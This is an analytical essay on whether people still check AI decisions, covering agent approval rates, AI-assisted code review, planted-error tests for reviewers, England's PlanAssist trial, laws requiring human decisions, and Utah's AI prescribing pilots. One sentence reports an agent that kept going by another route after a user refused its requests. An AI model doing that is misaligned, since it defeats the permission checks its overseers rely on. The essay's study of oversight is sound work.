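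People also require approval less often as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how people use its agent. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

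Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong, which resembles the control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which may have little to do with safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

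These records also suggest that empty sign-offs may not last where the law doesn't require them. Once a company can show that its users approve nearly everything, it has a good argument for removing the approval step. The third prediction could then describe a stage on the way to the first, in which competition removes people altogether.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that lighter review may do little damage. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. The company reached the target in April 2026. The share of changes that engineers later undid fell slightly.

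Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of changes roughly tripled, so people still commented on more changes than before, perhaps 1.7 times as many (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39). About nine times as many changes went through with no human review (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

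Reverts are a limited measure of review quality. Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. Revert counts therefore leave out unnoticed faults and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues make similar points, and describe their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

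The steady revert rate doesn't show that the silent approvals were checks. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the code may have improved, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. Any of these would be good news for the company, but wouldn't mean that its engineers were still examining the code they approved.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a clearer example of people still signing off on work but examining it less. Among code changes with no detectable AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes that used AI. This doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, because better code would also attract fewer comments.

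Reversal rates are a worse guide to the quality of permit decisions than of software, because a council can't easily undo a finished house extension. In England an applicant can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour who thinks the council wrongly approved an extension would have to go to court. Appeals will therefore reveal some of the mistakes that hurt applicants but very few that hurt neighbours.

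### How to tell whether a reviewer is checking

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 30% lets 35 through, although both sign every file.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations stopped | Correct ones overruled | Overrule rate | Wrong ones let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 40 | 0 | 4% | 10 |
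| Catches 30% of errors | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 35 |
| Overrules 4% at random | 2 | 38 | 4% | 48 |

An overrule rate of zero over thousands of cases would be a bad sign unless the AI makes almost no mistakes. But the best and worst reviewers in the table have the same rate, so somebody has to check whether the recommendations they overruled were wrong. The rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only five of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who caught 80% of those errors would have an overrule rate of 0.4%.

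Time per case can show that a reviewer isn't reading, because nobody can check a 12-page report in 40 seconds. How the reviewer uses that time also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries with planted errors and limited how many figures it could look up in the companies' accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but a planning officer who reads the draft without opening the plans is in much the same position as the AI reviewer with no lookups.

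Planting errors measures the catch rate directly. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A permit office could put a wrong measurement into one draft in 50, record whether the officer noticed, and correct it before the decision went out. The errors should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

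A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of an officer's catch rate. An officer who catches 16 out of 20 probably has a true rate between 58% and 92%, which is still precise enough to distinguish this officer from one who catches 30%.

A reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished. A clause in the October version of the US permitting bill would have penalised senior staff for late reviews, but it included no similar penalty for missed errors. An office could find out whether refusing is safe by looking at how often managers reverse refusals and whether officers who refuse more get worse appraisals. A refusal also has to stop the work. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route.

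### What PlanAssist's figures leave open

PlanAssist is a good system to test in these ways because planning officers in England already use it on real applications. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports the developer's main result, that the tool reduces the time to assess householder applications by up to 58%. The programme has grown to 15 councils for a 12-month trial, according to Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI speed up planning applications?*

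The 58% cut is in total time per case, which includes both collecting documents and judging the proposal. Suppose an officer used to spend 40 minutes collecting and 20 judging. A 58% cut leaves about 25 minutes. If the officer now spends five minutes collecting and 20 judging, the tool has shortened only the paperwork. If the officer spends 20 minutes collecting and five judging, most of the saving still comes from collecting, but the time for judgement has fallen by three-quarters. The councils would need to report the two times separately to show which happened.

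They would also need to publish how often officers change the tool's recommendation, how many of those changes an independent planner agrees with, and how many planted errors officers catch. If the tool were wrong on 5% of England's roughly 245,000 householder applications a year, officers who caught 80% of the errors would miss about 2,450, and officers who caught 30% would miss about 8,600.

Some of this is fairly easy to measure because the new councils are joining the trial in three groups. The ministry could compare approval rates and conditions in councils that have the tool with those in councils still waiting for it. It could also ask officers to record their own view of some applications before they see the tool's. Green mentions this as one of the few techniques that have improved how people use algorithmic advice. It would also show how often the tool changes an officer's mind.

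It is harder to tell from the tool's logs whether officers can refuse freely. The government wants faster decisions, and an officer who often disagrees with PlanAssist will be slower than one who doesn't. A council that ranks its officers by speed would penalise disagreement, even if its rules let every officer overrule the tool.

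## Which sectors are likely to keep people, and what forecasters expect

Legal limits on who can make a decision are a good first guide to which sectors will keep people. The law lets English councillors delegate planning decisions to a committee, an officer or another council, but not to software. A council can therefore press its planning officers to work faster, but can't easily do without them. A battery developer that wants an agent to order coolant valves needs no change in the law.

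### When the law requires a person

American law has let two programs contract with each other for about 25 years. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version, published by the state legislature as *Section 14*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. Both parties must first have agreed to deal electronically. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act largely fills the gap. Under it, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it binds.

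The act predates today's AI, but it defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program or other automated means that can act without review by an individual. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI purchasing agents can probably make binding deals.

The developer remains responsible for what its agent does. If the agent orders 3,000 valves instead of 30, the developer will probably have to pay for them or negotiate a return. Virginia has a separate law for software licences and similar deals. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-502.6. Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* lets a court grant relief if the agents' dealings resulted from fraud or an electronic mistake. It isn't clear that a foolish choice by an AI agent that is working properly would count as an electronic mistake.

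Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it with safeguards. A German householder refused permission for a loft conversion could rely on this right, but a valve maker that loses an order couldn't, because the rule protects only individuals.

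In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to satisfy the rule with a token human sign-off. The German credit agency Schufa calculated scores, and banks formally decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an official's signature might not satisfy the rule if the official always accepts the software's recommendation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the other way, allowing most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them ask for a human to intervene.

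The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that this requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published that July postponed it. For the uses that the act lists as high-risk, it now starts on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of electricity, so it might cover an AI that controlled the battery's cooling. It doesn't include ordinary purchasing or building permits. Even where the requirement applies, the person overseeing the system doesn't have to approve each action.

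Germany has the clearest rule on official decisions. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision leaves the authority no discretion or room for its own assessment. Notices about the fee that households pay for public broadcasting qualify under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, because the law fixes who owes what. A fire officer who can require either a second access road or a larger water tank is exercising discretion, so software couldn't make that decision alone.

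### Five features that protect a human step

Rules that require a human decision strongly protect the jobs of the people who make it, because the rules bind everyone. Competitors cannot gain an advantage by skipping the contracting officer at a federal agency or the officer who swears to a reactor company's application.

Personal liability gives people a reason to do the job properly. A doctor or engineer who could lose their licence over a bad approval will want to read the file and can justify refusing to be rushed. This protection is weaker if the employer can insure against the loss or pay someone enough to sign anyway.

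The third feature is irreversible harm. A firm that can cancel a software subscription can review the purchase at the end of the month, but a town has to examine a fire plan before there is a fire. Fourth, an organisation with few rivals loses little by being slow, although a minister's deadline or a staff shortage can still push it to automate.

The last feature is a counterparty that insists on a person, such as a lender that requires an engineer's opinion before it releases money. This is probably the least durable of the five, because the lender can change its terms without new legislation once its records show lower losses with the software.

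### Share trading and airline cockpits

Two industries that faced automation decades ago had opposite outcomes. In January 2005, when people on the trading floor still handled most of its orders, the New York Stock Exchange carried out 79% of the trading in the stocks it listed. By October 2009 that figure had fallen to 25%, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2010. Over the same period, the exchange cut the average time to execute a small order from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds.

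Competition caused most of this change, but regulators had first ended a protection for the New York floor. Under the old rules, other markets generally had to respect a better price on the floor, even if that meant waiting for somebody there to respond. New rules that took effect in 2007 protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately.

Regulators have dealt with the risk of trading errors through automatic limits, and people have not gone back to approving individual trades. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made trades over 45 minutes that lost the firm more than $460 million, and most of those trades stood. American brokers must now run automatic checks that block oversized or mistaken orders. The chief executive has to certify those checks every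 year, which makes a named person responsible for the system, though nobody is responsible for each trade.

Airliners went through the first part of the same process. In the 1940s a long-haul cockpit could hold two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced everyone but the pilots. Flight engineers lasted longest, until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. The process stopped there, and American and European rules still require two pilots on large airliners, although the autopilot does most of the flying.

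Airlines have a financial reason to want to cut cockpit crews further. If the second pilot costs $150 an hour, that comes to $2 per passenger on a two-hour flight with 150 passengers. Airlines made an average net profit of under $8 per passenger in 2025, according to their trade body, IATA. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied a modest first step, in which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies. In 2025 it concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having both pilots at the controls.

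| Feature | Share trading in 2005 | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person may decide | No | Yes, two licensed pilots |
| Personal liability | Mostly the firm's | The captain's, who is also on board |
| Harm that nobody can undo | Rarely; most losses are money | Yes |
| Few rivals | No | No |
| Counterparties who insist | No; investors wanted speed | Yes, pilots' unions and many passengers |

Airlines compete about as hard as stock exchanges do, so a human step can survive strong competition if the same rule applies to every competitor. We can't tell from these cases which of the other four features matters most, because all four were weak in trading and strong in the cockpit.

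The two-pilot rule also protected only two of the five jobs, because the other three had already gone. The remaining pilots spend much of a flight monitoring instruments. Regulators try to keep them capable of more than that by making them handle engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator, usually every six months. Planting errors in a planning officer's drafts has a similar purpose and costs less.

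### How Utah is withdrawing doctors' review

American states normally let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines, but Utah is testing whether software can do it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments.

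According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Doctors then withdraw from the decision in stages.

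| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy | Recommends and a person decides |
| Second | About 500 | Review prescriptions after the AI has issued them | Acts within set limits |
| Third | Everyone after that | Review a sample | Acts within set limits |

Accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists weekly reviews and then a monthly sample of at least 10%. It also states that two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage.

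To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no case that it should have blocked. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. Agreement is a weaker test if the doctors see the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, because many physicians and radiologists in the experiments adopted a wrong answer when they saw it first.

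The numbers are also small for detecting rare harm. If 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 600 such patients, it could still be as high as 0.5%, or one in 200. Checking only a sample of prescriptions is a slower way to find mistakes. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time, though the chance of missing them all three months in a row is only about 21%.

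According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, every prescription is still issued under the licence of a supervising doctor, who is legally the prescriber, and the company must insure itself or buy malpractice cover. Utah has therefore kept the personal liability while phasing out the review that liability is supposed to encourage. Much like the chief executive who certifies a broker's controls, the supervising doctor has a strong interest in good software but no chance to stop a particular prescription.

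A company must report any critical failure or severe reaction within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to doctors for review. Other Utah pilots set stricter tests. Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

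Members of Utah's medical licensing board tried and failed to stop an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's chatbot has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. They learned about it from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press), and 11 of them asked the state to halt it. The state's AI office declined, finding that Doctronic was "operating safely at the standard of care" (quoted in Hooper Lundy, 2026, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). In July, doctors were still checking every renewal. The office has since tightened the terms, requiring 250 checked prescriptions in each group of medicines before doctors stop checking every renewal in that group.

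Some objections are unresolved. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. Bressman has also argued elsewhere that an AI prescriber should meet standards as rigorous as a doctor's. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal permission.

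Competition explains little of the state's part in this. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. His office was willing to set aside a rule about who may decide, which suggests that such rules are less permanent than they look. It has been firmer about harm, excluding controlled drugs and emergency care, and says it is less willing to run a test when the possible harm is harder to undo.

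### Six sectors compared

The table applies the same five features to the purchases and permits in the earlier sections. Its last column is a judgement about what people will still do in about 2030.

| Sector | Must a person decide? | Can people undo a mistake? | Pressure from rivals | Who would insist on a person? | What people will probably still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small software purchases | No | Yes, by cancelling | Strong | Almost nobody | Set budgets and rules |
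| Supplier contracts | No | Often, at a price | Strong | Large suppliers, lenders | Negotiate the largest deals |
| US federal tenders | Yes | Often, if a bidder protests in time | Weak | Losing bidders, auditors | Sign awards and study disputed ones |
| Householder planning in England | Yes | Rarely, once the builders finish | Weak | Neighbours | Sign every decision and read the contested ones |
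| New medicines in the US | Yes | Only by withdrawing the drug, after some patients have taken it | Weak for the regulator, strong for companies | Doctors and patients | Weigh benefits against risks |
| US reactor licences | Yes | Not after a serious accident | Weak for the regulator, growing for applicants | The public, Congress | Question the safety analysis |

Drug and nuclear reactor approvals are the most likely to keep people who examine the substance of each application, because mistakes can be disastrous and there are few cases. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so its specialists have time to debate each one. England's councils decide well over 100,000 householder planning applications a year, and people beyond the immediate neighbours are unlikely to notice if an officer reads most of them in two minutes.

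Planning and public tenders are therefore where people are most likely to keep signing decisions after they stop examining the applications and bids themselves. Tenders are better protected against this than planning, because losing bidders can appeal.

People will probably keep negotiating the largest supplier contracts, while agents handle the rest. Agents already settle small contracts, and nothing in American contract law stops a company from raising the size limit. But the largest contracts involve a few suppliers who know that buyers need them, and a transformer maker with a four-year order book can refuse to negotiate with an agent.

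One project can fall under several rows of this table. Buying the battery's gas sensors is a small purchase that may soon involve no person, while the law requires an official to decide on its fire plan.

### What forecasters have said

Gartner (2025) made the boldest forecast about purchasing. In October, it predicted that by 2028 90% of buying between businesses would be "AI agent intermediated", pushing over $15 trillion of spending through AI agent exchanges. It gave no probability and didn't define "intermediated". The term might cover both a buyer who asks an agent for a list of valve makers and then telephones three of them, and an agent that orders the valves on its own.

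The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. If $15 trillion were 90% of all business buying, the total would be about $17 trillion. Companies worldwide buy roughly $100 trillion of goods and services from one another each year, so the 90% may refer to the number of purchases or to a narrower market. Early in 2026, only 6% of the procurement leaders in the Zycus survey were letting agents negotiate. Gartner's forecast could come true on a loose definition even if people still negotiated most large contracts.

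Gartner's later forecasts are less enthusiastic. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say the agents had made them more productive. In its predictions for 2027 and beyond, Gartner (2026) also expects that by the end of 2030 more than 10 billion agents will "clog public services" by submitting claims and applications for their owners. If that happens, permit offices will have a stronger reason to automate.

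Other forecasters have estimated when AI will be able to do people's jobs in general. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its estimates sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimates in a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November.

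| Forecaster | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | When will AI be able to replace the best human AI researchers, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown? | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century? | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
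| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Will an intelligence explosion yield AI better than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | When will AI bring full automation? | Median 2040 |

The two-decade gap between the first and third rows is partly due to differences between the questions. The panel had to name the year when AI would beat good professionals in every such occupation, so the answer depends on the hardest one. A panel member could expect AI to outperform buyers in 2028 and still answer 2050 because of, say, trial lawyers. The panel also answered before the AI advances of the second half of 2026, which led several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

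Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more directly. Erdil gives a lower probability even with a deadline one year later, but his question covers only AI that comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

All five questions are about what AI will be able to do, not whether a council is allowed to let it decide or whether a battery developer would want it to.

### Turning a capability forecast into a forecast about jobs

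A forecast about people's work needs three probabilities:

P(no person decides) = P(capable) × P(permitted, given capable) × P(adopted, given both)

One possible forecast is that by the end of 2030, software will decide most cases in a sector without anyone considering them individually. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any survey or model.

| Sector | Capable | Permitted, given capable | Adopted, given both | Result |
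|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small software purchases by large US firms | 95% | 98% | 60% | 56% |
| Householder planning in England | 85% | 15% | 50% | 6% |
| US reactor licences | 50% | 1% | 30% | 0.15% |

With these inputs, how soon AI matches experts affects the estimates far less than a new law would. If AI were certain to be capable by 2030, the estimate for planning would rise only from 6% to 7.5%, and the estimate for reactor licences only to 0.3%. If Parliament seemed likely to let software approve simple extensions, raising the chance of permission to 80%, the estimate for planning would be 34%.

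For software purchases, the result depends mainly on adoption. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations change slowly might estimate adoption at 20% instead of 60%, which would cut the result from 56% to 19%.

The second probability, that regulators give permission, should be estimated on the assumption that the system is capable, because regulators respond to performance. Utah would have been very unlikely to allow AI prescribing based on the chatbots of 2023, and its pilots now tie each reduction in doctors' review to a measured rate of agreement. A forecaster who didn't assume a capable system would count doubts about its capability twice.

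The calculation also counts a case as decided by an officer if the officer only signs it. For householder planning, it gives a 94% chance that officers will still decide most cases in 2030. If there is an even chance that those officers will by then approve most drafts without examining them, the chance that a person will actually check a typical loft conversion is about 47%.
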